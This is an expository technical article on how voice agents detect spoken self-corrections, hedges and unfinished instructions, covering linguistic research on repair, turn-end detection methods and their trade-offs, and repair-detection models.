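# Inferring a user's final intent from self-corrections, hedges and half-finished spoken instructions

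## How people correct, hedge and abandon spoken instructions

A voice agent is a program that acts on spoken requests, for instance by booking a flight, ordering groceries or deleting a file. People seldom speak to it in finished sentences. They change a detail halfway through, soften what they are asking for, or stop partway. To infer the final intent, the agent must work out what the speaker wants after these changes and avoid acting on earlier versions of the request. Since at least the 1970s, linguists and sociologists have studied how people correct their own speech. The question became more pressing for engineers once voice systems could spend money and send messages, because a missed correction can now make the system book the wrong ticket rather than just give an odd reply.

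### The parts of a self-repair

A traveller who tells an agent, "Book me a flight to New York, actually, wait, make that Boston," is making a self-repair, a correction of something the speaker has just said or begun to say. *Monitoring and self-repair in speech* (Levelt, 1983) describes the structure of self-repairs. *Preliminaries to a theory of speech disfluencies* (Shriberg, 1994) builds on that description in a study of more than 5,000 disfluencies, the general term for the fillers, repeated words and corrections that interrupt fluent speech.

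In "Book me a flight to New York, actually, wait, make that Boston", "New York" is the reparandum, the words that the correction withdraws. The interruption point comes right after it, where the speaker breaks off. "Actually", "wait" and "make that" are editing terms, which fill the gap before the correction. "Boston" is the replacement, which Levelt and Shriberg call the repair. Deleting the reparandum and the editing terms leaves a fluent request, "Book me a flight to Boston."

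Most disfluencies in spontaneous speech fit this pattern, according to Shriberg's *To 'errrr' is human* (2001), and self-repair can often be handled by deleting the withdrawn words, or reparandum. The reparandum averages only about a word and a half, according to figures cited in Hough and Purver's *Strongly Incremental Repair Detection* (2014). But speakers do not always stop right after the error. One of Levelt's speakers said "Go from left again to, uh, from pink again to blue". The wrong word was "left", but the speaker continued for two more words before going back to "from". In about a quarter of the repairs in Levelt's collection, the speaker continued for at least a syllable after the error. The withdrawn words can also be needed to understand what follows. In Heeman and Allen's (1999) example "Peter was, well, he was fired", deleting the first two words leaves "he" with no referent.

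Levelt collected 959 repairs from 53 Dutch speakers, who were describing patterns of coloured dots so that someone could redraw them from a tape. In 42% of the repairs, the speaker fixed an error. In another 30%, the first wording was acceptable and the speaker made it clearer or more exact, as in "a blue spot, a blue disc". A further 25% were hesitations or repeats in which no word changed. In only ten repairs (1%) did the speaker decide to say something else instead.

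That last figure probably understates what a booking agent will encounter. Levelt's speakers were describing a fixed picture and had nothing to choose, whereas a traveller may still be deciding between two cities while talking. The cause hardly matters for the agent in the New York case, because a slip of the tongue and a change of mind produce the same words, and the answer is Boston either way. Clarifications need more care, because someone who says "a table at Luigi's, the one on Main Street" has added a detail without withdrawing anything.

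Speakers often correct themselves without an editing term such as "uh", "no" or "wait". Levelt found no editing term in 42% of his repairs, and "uh" was by far the most common in the rest. "Nee", Dutch for "no", appeared on its own only 20 times, 17 of them after a wrong word. Hough and Purver found editing terms in only about 15% of repairs, though the two counts are not quite comparable because Levelt included hesitations in which an "uh" was the only sign of trouble. On either count, an agent that relies on hearing "no" or "wait" will miss many corrections.

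### Why the speaker gets the first chance

Levelt's speakers were talking to a tape recorder. In conversation, listeners could correct the speaker instead, but they usually don't. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks used recordings of everyday talk to explain why in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977). They distinguished who starts a repair from who completes it, which earlier writers had treated as a single question.

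Either the speaker or the listener can start a correction, and either can complete it. A speaker can do both, as in "this year, I mean this quarter". A listener can also prompt the speaker to make the correction. For example, when one man said that Al was there, someone asked "He is?", and the man replied "Well, he was." When a speaker is trying to remember a first name, someone else can supply it. Least often, a listener both starts and completes the correction by supplying a different word.

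The order in which people get chances to make a correction explains much of this. The speaker can correct a word within the same turn, and most self-started repairs happen there. The speaker's second chance comes in the transition space, Schegloff and colleagues' term for roughly the beat after a turn that could be complete. The listener's turn comes next, and after it the speaker has another chance. Listeners rarely break in before their turn, and they often pause briefly before speaking, which gives the speaker extra time.

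When listeners do respond to a problem, they typically point it out ("Huh?", "Who?", "Met whom?") and leave the speaker to fix it, even when they know the correction. In one recording, a man calls a waitress a waiter, his friend says only "Wait-er?", and the man replies, "Waitress, sorry."

"Preference" here describes how talk is organised, not what anyone wants. Listeners rarely correct a speaker outright, and the one apparent exception Schegloff and colleagues noticed was adults talking to children. They explain that a listener who understood well enough to correct also understood well enough to give the reply that was due, so a correction displaces that reply and tends to sound like disagreement. Listeners who correct anyway often soften it into a guess, such as "You mean narrow?"

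Their argument rests on close reading of examples and reports no frequencies, so "vastly more common" is a judgement based on listening to many recordings. The transcripts show listeners waiting, so there is better evidence for the order in which people get the chance to correct than for how much more common self-correction is. The order is also what matters for a voice agent. One recorded speaker says "He's stage manager", falls silent for two seconds, then says "He's actually first assistant." An agent that acts as soon as a sentence could be complete removes the chance that speaker used. Some corrections come even later, after the other party has replied, when an action may already be under way.

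### What each form does to the request

Disfluency researchers sort these forms by how the words change, but an agent needs to sort them by what happens to the instruction. Two forms that sound alike can require opposite treatment.

| Form | Example | Effect on the request |
|---|---|---|
| Filler | "Book, um, a table for four" | None, though the speaker may still be planning |
| Repetition | "Send it to the, the whole team" | None |
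| Self-repair of a detail | "A table for four, no, six" | One value changes and the rest stands |
| Fresh start | "Can you move my, just cancel the dentist" | Everything said so far goes and a new request takes its place |
| Hedge | "Around seven", "maybe an aisle seat" | Nothing goes, but a value loosens or a demand weakens |
| Abandoned instruction | "Could you send Maria the" | No complete request exists |

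A fresh start is a kind of self-repair that abandons the whole sentence so far. It has its own row because keeping the old details would be a mistake. In the example, the appointment should not be moved. Hedges are the easiest to mishandle because they occur among the "um"s and sound like them. A clean-up step that removes both will turn "around seven" into "seven" and "I guess cancel it" into a firm order.

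The words alone do not show whether a speaker is correcting, hedging or offering a choice. Levelt's speakers used "of", Dutch for "or", 47 times as an editing term, 32 of them to replace a wrong word, but in a booking "Thursday or Friday" usually offers a choice. From the transcript alone, "New York, maybe Boston" could be a correction or a hedge.

In the 1977 recordings, one caller begins to ask whether the other person has any records, restarts the next clause several times, swears, and abandons the attempt. The other person asks, "What'd you say?" rather than guessing, and the caller admits to having terrible trouble talking.

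### How often it happens

Disfluency is common when people talk to each other and much rarer in the older recordings of people talking to machines. Shriberg compared three collections of American English. Switchboard contains telephone conversations between strangers on set topics, and AMEX contains calls from real customers to travel agents. In ATIS, 523 people solved invented travel problems by speaking to a computer. Oviatt's *Predicting and Managing Spoken Disfluencies During Human-Computer Interaction* compares several kinds of human speech with her own experiments from the early 1990s, in which 44 people made bookings and did calculations using what they thought was an automatic system, though a hidden assistant produced the responses.

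| Setting | Disfluencies per 100 words | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person telephone call | 8.83 | Oviatt |
| Telephone call through an interpreter | 6.25 | Oviatt |
| Switchboard and AMEX calls | about 6 | Shriberg |
| Face-to-face dialogue | 5.50 | Oviatt |
| Monologue into a tape recorder | 3.60 | Oviatt |
| Simulated computer, free speech | 1.74 to 1.87 | Oviatt |
| Simulated computer, filling in a form | 0.78 to 0.87 | Oviatt |
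| ATIS, speech to a computer | about 0.8 | Shriberg |

People produce fewer harmless disfluencies when they speak to a computer, but they make corrections that change a booking about as often. In Shriberg's breakdown by type, the whole difference between ATIS and the human calls came from filled pauses, repetitions, and deletions, in which the speaker drops an opening and begins again. Substitutions, as in the New York and Boston example, occurred at roughly the same rate in all three collections.

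Oviatt found that corrections of content made up 25% of the spoken disfluencies in her booking tasks and 34% when people were reading out figures. The disfluency rate rose with utterance length, from 0.66 per 100 words in utterances of up to six words to 3.80 in those of thirteen to eighteen. Her fitted line for this rate is −0.32 + 0.26 × the number of words in the utterance, and length alone accounted for 77% of the variation.

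For a fifteen-word request, the line gives about 3.6 disfluencies per 100 words, or roughly one disfluency every two requests. If a quarter of those are content corrections, about one request in seven or eight contains a corrected detail. This estimate is rough because the share may shift with length, but it is close to the 10% of spontaneous utterances that contain self-correction according to the earlier studies cited by Nakatani and Hirschberg (1994).

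Present-day agents may well encounter more disfluency than this. Many ATIS users had a push-to-talk button and could plan a sentence before recording it, and Shriberg notes that rates are higher without one. People talking to an agent on an open phone line don't have that chance to plan. Some Switchboard speakers had about three times the average rate. Faster talkers tended to abandon the start of a sentence and begin again, while slower ones tended to repeat words. Designing the exchange to prompt people for one field at a time removed 60 to 70% of the disfluencies in Oviatt's tasks.

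### Why typing hides the editing

People who type also make errors and change their minds, but they usually edit the message before sending it, whereas speakers correct themselves aloud. Gosai, Vuong and colleagues (2025) base a test for speech models on this difference in *Audio MultiChallenge*. In their example, a shopper says "Let's make it four yuccas, hmm no six," where a typed order would just read "six".

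Oviatt's study offers some evidence that the difference lies in what reaches the recipient, since people seem to revise at a similar rate in speech and handwriting. Her participants made 1.26 disfluencies and self-corrections per 100 words when speaking and 1.39 when writing by hand on a tablet, a gap too small to be statistically reliable. The categories don't match exactly (handwriting has misspellings and no "um"), and she did not test typing.

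When people type, they press a send button to mark the endpoint, the moment at which the system treats them as finished. Speech has no such signal, so the software has to estimate the endpoint. Interpreting speech is also harder for language models because, as Gosai and colleagues point out, developers train them on prompts that the writers had already cleaned up, which contain fewer retracted words than speech does.

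### From sound to action

Most deployed voice agents are cascaded systems, according to *DuplexCascade* (2026). One component transcribes the speech, a language model reads the text and decides what to do, and another component speaks the answer. To act, the model issues a tool call, a structured request to other software, such as a flight search with the destination as one of its arguments. The system usually begins to respond only after a voice activity detector, which separates speech from silence, decides that the user has stopped speaking.

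The system can act on the traveller's sentence too early, at the first pause, because "Book me a flight to New York" is already a complete and sensible instruction. If the traveller hesitates long enough after it, the turn detector ends the turn, the language model receives exactly those words, and it makes a tool call with New York as the destination. The transcript is accurate, but the correction arrives as a new turn after the system has already acted.

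Waiting for the whole sentence prevents that failure, but a system can still receive a correction and use the old value. *LTS-VoiceAgent* (2026) describes a user who corrects "3 hours" to "2 hours" while dictating a calculation. One comparison system waited until the user had finished, but still used the 3 and answered 12 instead of 36. A second started reasoning too soon, on the words "um no". This is a single case, chosen by the developers of a rival design.

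Full-duplex systems listen and speak at the same time, so a user can correct them in the middle of a reply. Some use a single model for everything. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026), for example, presents an openly released model that listens, speaks and makes tool calls. DuplexCascade instead achieves full-duplex behaviour with a cascade, passing speech along in short chunks rather than whole turns. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (2025) reports that streaming cascades are easier to inspect but can get out of sync and carry errors from one stage to the next, while unified models often respond faster but cost more to train. In *VocalBench-DF* (2025), the speech models handled disfluent input worse than a pipeline that transcribed it first, so access to raw audio doesn't guarantee that a model will understand corrections.

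Continuous listening gets the word "Boston" into the system sooner, but by itself it doesn't stop a New York booking already in progress. Many designs save time by drafting or launching a tool call, here called a prepared action, before the instruction is known to be complete. After its commit point, the action can have effects that nobody can simply withdraw. A flight search has no such effects, because the agent can discard the results, but a purchase does. If the New York purchase passes its commit point before the correction takes effect, the result is what *RASSG* (2026) calls stale execution. This counts as a failure even if the agent then books Boston correctly, because the traveller now has two tickets. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise says that an early guess at the request may guide searches and draft plans but should not authorise anything irreversible.

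## Telling a pause from the end of an instruction

Before an agent can act on a spoken instruction, it has to establish that the speaker has finished. Half a second of silence is very weak evidence of this, because people often pause for longer in the middle of a turn than they leave between turns. *TurnBench* (Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of silence in 30 hours of studio conversation between pairs of voice actors. The median pause within a turn was 0.51 seconds, while the median gap between turns was 0.38 seconds when the next speaker waited for the first to finish. The figures for the Switchboard telephone calls were almost the same, at 0.51 and 0.36 seconds.

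### How listeners foresee the end of a turn

People cope with pauses because they don't wait for silence before responding. In the studio recordings, excluding interruptions, the next speaker started talking a median of 151 ms before the current turn ended.

Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson proposed in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (1974) that speakers build turns out of units, which can be words, phrases, clauses or sentences. A listener who recognises the kind of unit under way can predict where it will end. For example, a listener who hears "Book me a flight to" knows that the speaker still needs to give a destination. The end of a unit is a transition-relevance place, a point at which someone else may start speaking.

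At the end of a unit, the current speaker may already have chosen who goes next, for instance by asking that person a question. If not, the first person to start gets the turn. If nobody starts, the current speaker may carry on to the end of another unit, where the same rules apply. So the speaker can change at the end of a unit but doesn't have to. After "Book me a flight to New York", the traveller may be done or may add "on Friday", and the silence begins the same way in both cases.

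Most of the points where an utterance could grammatically end are not the end of the speaker's turn, so listeners also use intonation and purpose to identify the real ending. A falling pitch and a drawn-out last syllable suggest that the speaker is giving up the turn. Purpose matters because "Monday" is a complete answer to "Which day?" but not a complete request at the start of a call. Researchers disagree about which cues listeners need. De Ruiter and colleagues found in 2006 that grammar and meaning were enough, according to *Spiking Neural Networks for Early Prediction in Human Robot Collaboration* (2018). But *Less can be More* (Sharon, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that listeners can predict an ending from intonation without the words. Both findings could be true if the cues usually occur together.

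### Waiting for a fixed silence

The simplest endpoint detector is a timer that starts when speech stops and resets if speech resumes. *The Trade-off Was in the Labels* (2026) calls this the default in deployed systems. OpenAI's voice interface also uses a silence timer by default, and the example configuration in its guide, *Voice activity detection (VAD)*, waits 500 ms. Together AI, which hosts speech models, suggests 1,000 ms for phone calls so that the timer doesn't split sentences at pauses.

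Suppose a user says "Move the dentist to Monday", pauses for 900 ms, and adds "no, Tuesday".

| | 500 ms threshold | 1,200 ms threshold |
|---|---|---|
| First endpoint | 500 ms into the pause | 1,200 ms after "Tuesday" |
| Instruction passed on | "Move the dentist to Monday" | "Move the dentist to Monday, no, Tuesday" |
| Wait after every finished turn | 0.5 s | 1.2 s |
| Total wait over ten turns | 5 s | 12 s |

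With the shorter threshold, the system ends the turn 400 ms before the user says "no", and a fast tool call may already have moved the appointment. The longer threshold captures the whole sentence but adds 700 ms to every turn, including those without a correction.

By the previous section's estimate, about one request in seven or eight contains a corrected detail. If a quarter of those corrections followed a pause of between 500 and 1,200 ms, the longer threshold would catch the correction in about one request in thirty, adding some 21 seconds of waiting across all requests for each one caught. The quarter is a guess, but even so, no single threshold suits every request. That much waiting is worthwhile if it prevents the purchase of a wrong non-refundable ticket, but not if the user is only asking about the weather.

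Some pauses within a turn last longer than even 1,200 ms. In *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?*, Bayrak, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) studied six Turkish video calls and found that a 500 ms timer would have fired during 297 of 633 pauses within turns (47%). To reduce that to 10%, the timer had to wait 1,380 ms at the end of every turn. These were conversations between people, so the figures may be different for short commands. *Next-Turn* (2026) shows the same trade-off at shorter settings. Raising the threshold from 320 to 640 ms cut early interruptions from 60% to 27%, but accuracy at detecting the endpoint within 320 ms fell from 33.9% to 5.0%.

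Slow replies can make a short threshold look safer than it is. In *People Making Conversation*, Bastani and Modarressi (2026) played recorded pauses of at least 600 ms to live voice systems. OpenAI's GPT Realtime spoke during 26% of the pauses with a 300 ms threshold and 17% with a 500 ms threshold. Only 1 to 2% of the pauses drew no reply at all. Most replies came after the person had resumed speaking. Late replies matter as much as prompt ones for an agent with tools, because the timer has usually run out before the speaker resumes and the agent could already have started a tool call.

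### Adding words and intonation

A second method, which OpenAI offers as "semantic VAD", uses a classifier to estimate whether the turn is complete and waits longer when it seems unfinished. OpenAI gives the example of a user trailing off with "uhhm", which results in a low estimated probability that the turn has ended and a longer timeout. Developers can set the "eagerness" of semantic VAD to low, medium or high, with medium as the default. LiveKit, a framework for building voice agents, turns semantic VAD on by default in its add-on for OpenAI's models, while OpenAI's own interface defaults to the silence timer. The same model can therefore cut users off at different points depending on the software around it.

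Bayrak and colleagues tested a version with two timers. When the short one runs out, the system checks a score based on the words so far. If the score is high, the system ends the turn at once; otherwise it lets the longer timer run. In their simulation, this saved a little under 0.1 seconds per turn compared with a single timer that interrupted equally often, a small reduction in a 1.38-second wait.

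The dentist example suggests why the gain is small. "Move the dentist to Monday" is a complete sentence, so a classifier that uses only the words will probably rate it as finished and end the turn when the short timer runs out, before the user makes the correction. It would do better with "Move the dentist to, uh", which is clearly unfinished. Word-based detection therefore protects half-finished instructions better than it protects corrections, which often follow a complete sentence.

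Intonation seems to help more than words do. Sharon, Arumugam and colleagues trained the same detector on every combination of sound, prosody (pitch and silence patterns) and words, and tested it on 5,000 turns from customer-service calls. With sound and prosody, the detector ended 7.8% of turns too early, with a median delay of 400 ms. With words alone, it ended 74.8% too early, because a turn of about ten seconds usually contains several complete clauses. Adding words to sound and prosody raised the early endings to 10.7%. However, the detector used words continuously, and the researchers suggest that words might work better if used only to stop it from ending a turn when the sentence is clearly incomplete.

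A detector's training data also affects how often it mistakes a pause for the end of a turn. Sharon, Hacioglu and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Speech Genre for End-of-Turn Detector Training*, trained one detector on phone conversations and an identical one on single requests to machines. On unfamiliar conversations, the conversational detector fired early in 6.6% of turns and the request detector in 44.7%. The request detector had seen few long pauses inside a turn and tended to treat the first long pause as the end. The conversational detector also fired early less often on short voice commands, at 29.1% against 41.1%. Recordings of commands contain too little hesitation to be good training material on their own, even for an agent that takes commands.

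A detector trained to recognize turn endings in one language may also work in others. Sharon, Hacioglu and Stolcke (2026), in *Towards Multilingual End-of-Turn Detection using Frozen Speech Encoders*, trained a small detector on one of five languages and tested it on the other four. It ranked turn endings above ongoing speech almost as well as a detector trained on the test language, even in Mandarin, where pitch also distinguishes words.

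Classifiers can also fail by waiting too long. In Spanish phone negotiations, LiveKit's detector treated the caller's turn as unfinished in 31.2% of responses and waited its maximum of 2.5 seconds instead of the usual 578 ms, according to *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026). Transcription had nearly always finished by then, so the endpoint decision delayed the reply.

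A learned detector does not always beat a timer. The detector in *Voice-Light* (2026) separated finished from unfinished turns well on synthetic speech but did little better than chance on human speech. Even after further training on human recordings, it did no better than simple timing rules, and an 800 ms timeout ended most turns. *TamilEOT* (2026) reports a better result from live calls, with 35% fewer broken-up utterances and 120 ms of extra delay, but the test covered only one speaker and seven stretches of speech per condition.

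### Predicting continuously, or letting the model choose

A third kind of detector updates its estimate many times a second while the person is still talking, rather than waiting for a pause, much as a human listener anticipates the end of a unit. Voice activity projection (VAP) predicts which of the two speakers will be talking in the next moments, and the system marks an endpoint when the current speaker becomes less likely to keep talking. *Next-Turn* instead predicts how long until speech starts again. Its best model interrupted early in 5.0% of cases and reached 86.7% on the 320 ms measure, much better than the silence timers in the same test.

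Full-duplex models can do without a separate detector. *DuplexSLA* (2026), for example, describes a model that processes speech in 160 ms chunks and itself labels pauses, interruptions and short acknowledgements such as "yes". In principle, such a model can stay quiet through a pause because nothing forces it to respond. In Bastani and Modarressi's test, the full-duplex models Moshi and PersonaPlex stayed silent at 39% and 22% of pauses, respectively, far more often than the systems with silence timers. But they spoke during 29% and 34%, usually within 400 ms. Training data seems to be part of the cause. *Full-duplex Spoken Language Modeling with Discrete Diffusion* (2026) reports that adding fast telephone conversation to its model's training made the model reply sooner and handle pauses worse.

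Jiang and colleagues compared 14 systems on the same recordings. They counted a detection if it came within three seconds of the turn's end.

| System | Method | Turn ends detected | Pauses taken for turn ends | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI server VAD | Silence timer | 95.5% | 52.5% | 282 ms |
| OpenAI semantic VAD | Classifier plus timer | 30.3% | 1.8% | 793 ms |
| SmartTurn v3 | Classifier on audio | 75.2% | 4.7% | 1,017 ms |
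| VAP | Continuous prediction | 84.5% | 5.5% | 368 ms |
| Moshi | Full-duplex model | 23.3% | 4.4% | 702 ms |

VAP has the best balance here. The comparison may favor it, because Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the predictors they could retrain on similar conversations but tested the commercial tools unmodified. Moshi's delay includes the time it takes to produce a reply, and its low detection rate is partly due to its tendency to fall silent in long sessions. The two OpenAI rows give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in endpoint method. Semantic VAD nearly eliminated false endpoints but missed most real ones within the three seconds. Bastani and Modarressi found a similar tradeoff with GPT Realtime at the setting that waits longest, where it spoke during only 6% of pauses but its first words came a median of six seconds after the pause had ended.

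### Speakers whose pauses are longer

Developers tune these systems mostly on fluent speakers. In *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, Lea, Huang and colleagues (2023) measured how Apple's speech software performs for people who stutter. Stuttering can involve blocks, in which the speaker tries to say a word but little or no sound comes out, and a detector can easily mistake a block for the end of the request.

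Lea and colleagues began with a detector set to cut off 3% of requests from the general population. On recordings from 41 people with moderate or severe stutters, it cut off 23.8% of requests, and seven people lost more than half of theirs. The more often someone's speech blocked, the more often the detector cut them off. Without changing the model, the researchers then raised the probability it had to reach before ending the turn, choosing three new thresholds from recordings of 50 other people who stutter.

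| Detector tuned for | Requests cut off | Median delay after speech |
|---|---|---|
| General population | 23.8% | 450 ms |
| Mild stutter | 4.9% | 1,670 ms |
| Moderate stutter | 2.5% | 2,190 ms |
| Severe stutter | 0.8% | 3,100 ms |

The first step removes about four in five cut-offs and adds 1.2 seconds of delay. The last step adds another 0.9 seconds and prevents cut-offs in fewer than two requests in a hundred. The team replayed recordings, so no users experienced these delays, and the results don't show which delays users would accept. A setting for each user would at least limit the wait to people who benefit from it.

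In the accompanying survey, 25 of 61 people who stutter said that voice assistants always or often cut them off. One wrote that feeling rushed "makes my speech worse", which suggests that a short threshold can lead to more pauses and so more interruptions. Some phones let users hold down a button while speaking, so the assistant doesn't have to guess when they have finished. All 27 respondents who had used this feature found it useful, but it isn't available to callers on an ordinary phone line.

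The evidence is less direct for people with dementia. They pause more often and speak in shorter stretches, according to work cited in *Developing Conversational Speech Systems for Robots to Detect Speech Biomarkers of Cognition* (2025). *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) reports slower speech and recommends later endpoints, but does not test them. Second-language speakers may face the same problem when they stop to search for a word. Nobody seems to have published cut-off rates for either group like those for stuttering, so it is unknown how large the problem is or how much retuning would help.

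### Why an endpoint is enough for a reply but not for a purchase

*Voice Agents* separates the endpoint from the decision to commit, which can happen at a different moment and depends on whether the agent has enough evidence to act on its current interpretation.

A turn detector can be accurate enough for replying but not for sending a payment. The *TurnBench* recordings contain 8,197 turn ends and 4,254 pauses within turns. At the rates in the table above, about 22% of the endpoints from OpenAI's silence timer would fall in the middle of a turn, compared with about 3% of those from VAP. When an agent replies too early, the user can talk over it and carry on. But if it sends payments too early even one time in thirty, some of them will go to the wrong person or be for the wrong amount.

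Suppose *p* is the chance that the user is about to change the instruction, *L* the loss from acting on the old version, and *w* the loss from waiting a little longer. Acting now makes sense only when *p* × *L* is less than *w*. At any given moment, *p* is the same for a reply and a purchase, but *L* is a second of awkwardness for the reply and the price of a ticket for the purchase. Evidence that the user has finished can therefore be strong enough to justify the reply but far too weak to justify the purchase.

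Better detection lowers *p* but can't bring it to zero. The man who said "He's stage manager" may well have finished his turn before he corrected himself two seconds later. If so, even a perfect detector would have marked an endpoint there, and an agent that acted on it would have used the wrong job title.

An agent can use a different wait for each decision. In the dentist example, it could start replying after 500 ms but wait longer before changing the calendar, perhaps drafting the change while it waits. If the user then says "no, Tuesday" 400 ms later, they talk over the start of the reply, but the appointment hasn't moved.

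## Working out which words a correction replaces

If the user in the dentist example says "no, Tuesday" before the agent moves the appointment, the agent still has to work out what Tuesday replaces. It must recognize the correction, find where the words being replaced (the reparandum) begin, attach the replacement to the right argument of the tool call, and keep everything else. This is easy with "Move the dentist to Monday, no, Tuesday", because Monday is the only day in the request. In longer requests, the replacement could fit in more places, and an agent that discards too much may drop the detail of which appointment to move.

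### Grammar and parallel structure as clues

Levelt's 1983 study includes a rule that a correction is well formed if completing the broken-off phrase and joining it to the replacement with "and" produces a grammatical sentence. "Did you book the hotel, uh, cancel the hotel?" passes because "Did you book the hotel and cancel the hotel?" is grammatical. "Did you book the hotel, uh, you cancel the hotel?" fails, and it also sounds wrong as a correction. A program can use the rule to discard unlikely guesses about where the replaced words begin.

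Some clear corrections break the rule. "Book a table for four, no wait, we'll be six" sounds odd with "and" in place of "no wait", but it clearly asks for a table for six. The rule also accepts ordinary lists, so it doesn't distinguish a correction from a list when the speaker leaves out the editing term. For example, "Add milk, oat milk" could mean one item or two.

Levelt also suggested that listeners use the first word of the replacement to find where the replaced words begin. If the same word occurs earlier, the replacement starts from there. In "from left again to, uh, from pink again to blue", the second "from" matches the first, so the correction replaces everything from the first "from" up to the "uh". Otherwise, listeners look for the most recent word of the same class, so "Boston" replaces "New York". Hough and Purver note that speakers often back up to a preposition but tend to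 restart the sentence rather than back up to a verb.

Parallel structure doesn't help when the replacement has a different form from the words it replaces, as in "Friday, no, the day after". There are many such cases. In Switchboard, only 39% of the patterns that match replaced words to their replacements occur more than once, so a program can't simply memorise them.

### Detecting a repair from the words

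Noisy-channel models treat a sentence containing a self-correction, Y, as a garbled version of the fluent sentence the speaker meant, X. The program looks for the X that maximises P(X) × P(Y | X). P(X) is the probability of X as fluent English and comes from a language model trained on cleaned transcripts. P(Y | X) is the probability that someone who meant X would say Y, and comes from a second model that learns how speakers copy, drop, add or swap words when they correct themselves.

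For "a flight to New York, no, to Boston", the candidate "a flight to Boston" does well because it is fluent and the spoken version differs from it only by an editing term, a repeated "to" and a swapped place name. Fresh starts are harder because the abandoned words may not resemble the new ones.

These models are also slow to decide, since the resemblance shows only once most of the replacement has arrived. An incremental version that Zwarts and colleagues published in 2010 needed an average of 4.6 words of the replacement, or about a second and a half at three words per second. Hough and Purver built STIR (short for "strongly incremental repair detection") to decide sooner. It processes "John likes, uh, loves Mary" as follows:

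1. It recognises "uh" as a typical editing term and sets it aside.
2. At "loves", it detects a sudden drop in fluency and marks the start of a replacement.
3. It searches back up to seven words for the point where cutting the intervening words would most improve the sentence. Cutting "likes" gives "John loves".
4. It finds the end of the replacement by comparing it with the reparandum.

STIR's main fluency measure compares how likely a word is after the previous two words with how common it is in general:

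WML = log₂ p(word | previous two words) ÷ −log₂ p(word)

A value of −1 means the context doesn't change how likely the word is. Values closer to zero mean the word fits its context, and values below −1 mean it fits badly. In held-out Switchboard data, the average was −1.457 at the start of a replacement and −0.736 elsewhere. For a word that occurs once in a thousand words of ordinary speech, those averages correspond to a chance of about 1 in 23,500 at the start of a replacement and 1 in 160 elsewhere.

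The backward search uses the same measure. Cutting at the true start of the reparandum raised WML by 0.223 on average, while cutting at other nearby words lowered it by 0.058. STIR also uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, to compare what could follow the start of the reparandum with what could follow the start of the replacement. If the speaker has gone back to the same point in the sentence, the two distributions should be close.

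An editing term just before a word was one of the least useful clues that a replacement was starting, ranking 22nd of STIR's 23 features.

| Measure on Switchboard | Incremental noisy channel | STIR |
|---|---|---|
| F-score for reparandum words, whole utterance | 0.778 | 0.779 |
| Mean F-score while the utterance is in progress | 0.694 | 0.718 |
| Words from start of replacement to detection | 4.6 | 1.0 |
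| Words from start of reparandum to detection | 7.5 | 2.6 |

The F-score combines precision, the share of marked words that were withdrawn, with recall, the share of withdrawn words that the program marked. If the two were equal, a score of 0.78 would mean that the program missed about one in five withdrawn words and wrongly marked a similar number. STIR is much faster than the noisy-channel model but no more accurate by the end of the utterance. Its detection times cover only the repairs it found, and both programs worked from hand-made transcripts, which are cleaner than what a live agent receives.

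STIR's speed also leads it to change some of its own labels unnecessarily. With the settings that gave the best final score, 3.9% of its changes were unnecessary. Settings chosen to balance speed, stability and accuracy reduced that to 0.9%, but also lowered the F-score to 0.754. For an agent, each unnecessary change could mean redrafting a tool call.

### Leaving the job to a language model

Many current agents have no separate repair detector and leave corrections to the language model that fills in the tool call. In *Mind the Pause*, Kumar, Gain and Ekbal instead use a separate tagger to mark the disfluent words, then have a language model rewrite the transcript. They argue that simply deleting the marked words often damages the grammar of what remains.

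*Conversational Speech Reveals Structural Robustness Failures in SpeechLLM Backbones* (Teleki, Janjur and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models can pick out the words to remove. The models were given hand-corrected Switchboard transcripts and asked for fluent versions. The correct answer keeps every fluent word in its original order, so a model loses points if it paraphrases or drops any of them.

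Some models deleted too little, some deleted too much, some did both, and others, including GPT-4o, struck a good balance. Reasoning models such as o4-mini tended to delete fluent words. Larger models in a family scored higher but usually had the same bias as smaller ones. Splitting the transcripts into pieces of about four sentences helped, even for models that could process much longer texts.

Training on the task raised GPT-4o-mini's F-score from the mid-70s to the mid-90s on a 100-point scale, and Llama-3B's from the high 60s to above 90. But GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on a school mathematics test fell by 0.35, and Llama-3B's on a general knowledge test fell by 0.25. An agent needs those abilities for the rest of its work, so a small separate model for repairs may be better. These scores can't be compared with STIR's, because the language models also had to remove fillers and phrases such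 as "you know". The models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

For spoken commands, Teleki and colleagues recommend models that delete too little rather than too much. In a payment request, for example, later stages can still work out the amount if the model leaves "two hundred, no, three hundred" as it is, but they can't recover the date if the model deletes "on Friday" because it looked like part of a false start.

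Filling in a tool call is harder than cleaning a transcript, because the model may have to choose values while the user is still talking. GPT-Realtime did best of the six voice agents in *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) but failed more than 40% of the scenarios with a self-correction.

### What the transcriber removes first

In a cascaded system, the language model can only resolve corrections that reach it. According to *Learning to Hear Hesitation* (Kordt, Pekarek Rosin et al., 2026), speech recognisers are often optimised to leave out disfluencies. Some services offer this as a setting. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti et al., 2026) tested Gemini's "Smart" mode and an equivalent ElevenLabs setting on messages that one person read aloud. With these settings on, the error rate measured against what the reader was supposed to say fell from 6.9% to 3.9% for Gemini and from 12.8% to 5.1%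 for ElevenLabs.

That helps with dictation, where the user can check the text before sending it. In a voice agent, the user may never see the transcript. If the clean-up turns "two hundred, no, three hundred" into "three hundred", the agent gets the right amount but no sign that the user hesitated over it. If it keeps "two hundred" instead, the agent gets a fluent order with the wrong amount and no sign of a mistake. Removing only the "no" leaves "two hundred three hundred dollars", which could become 200,300.

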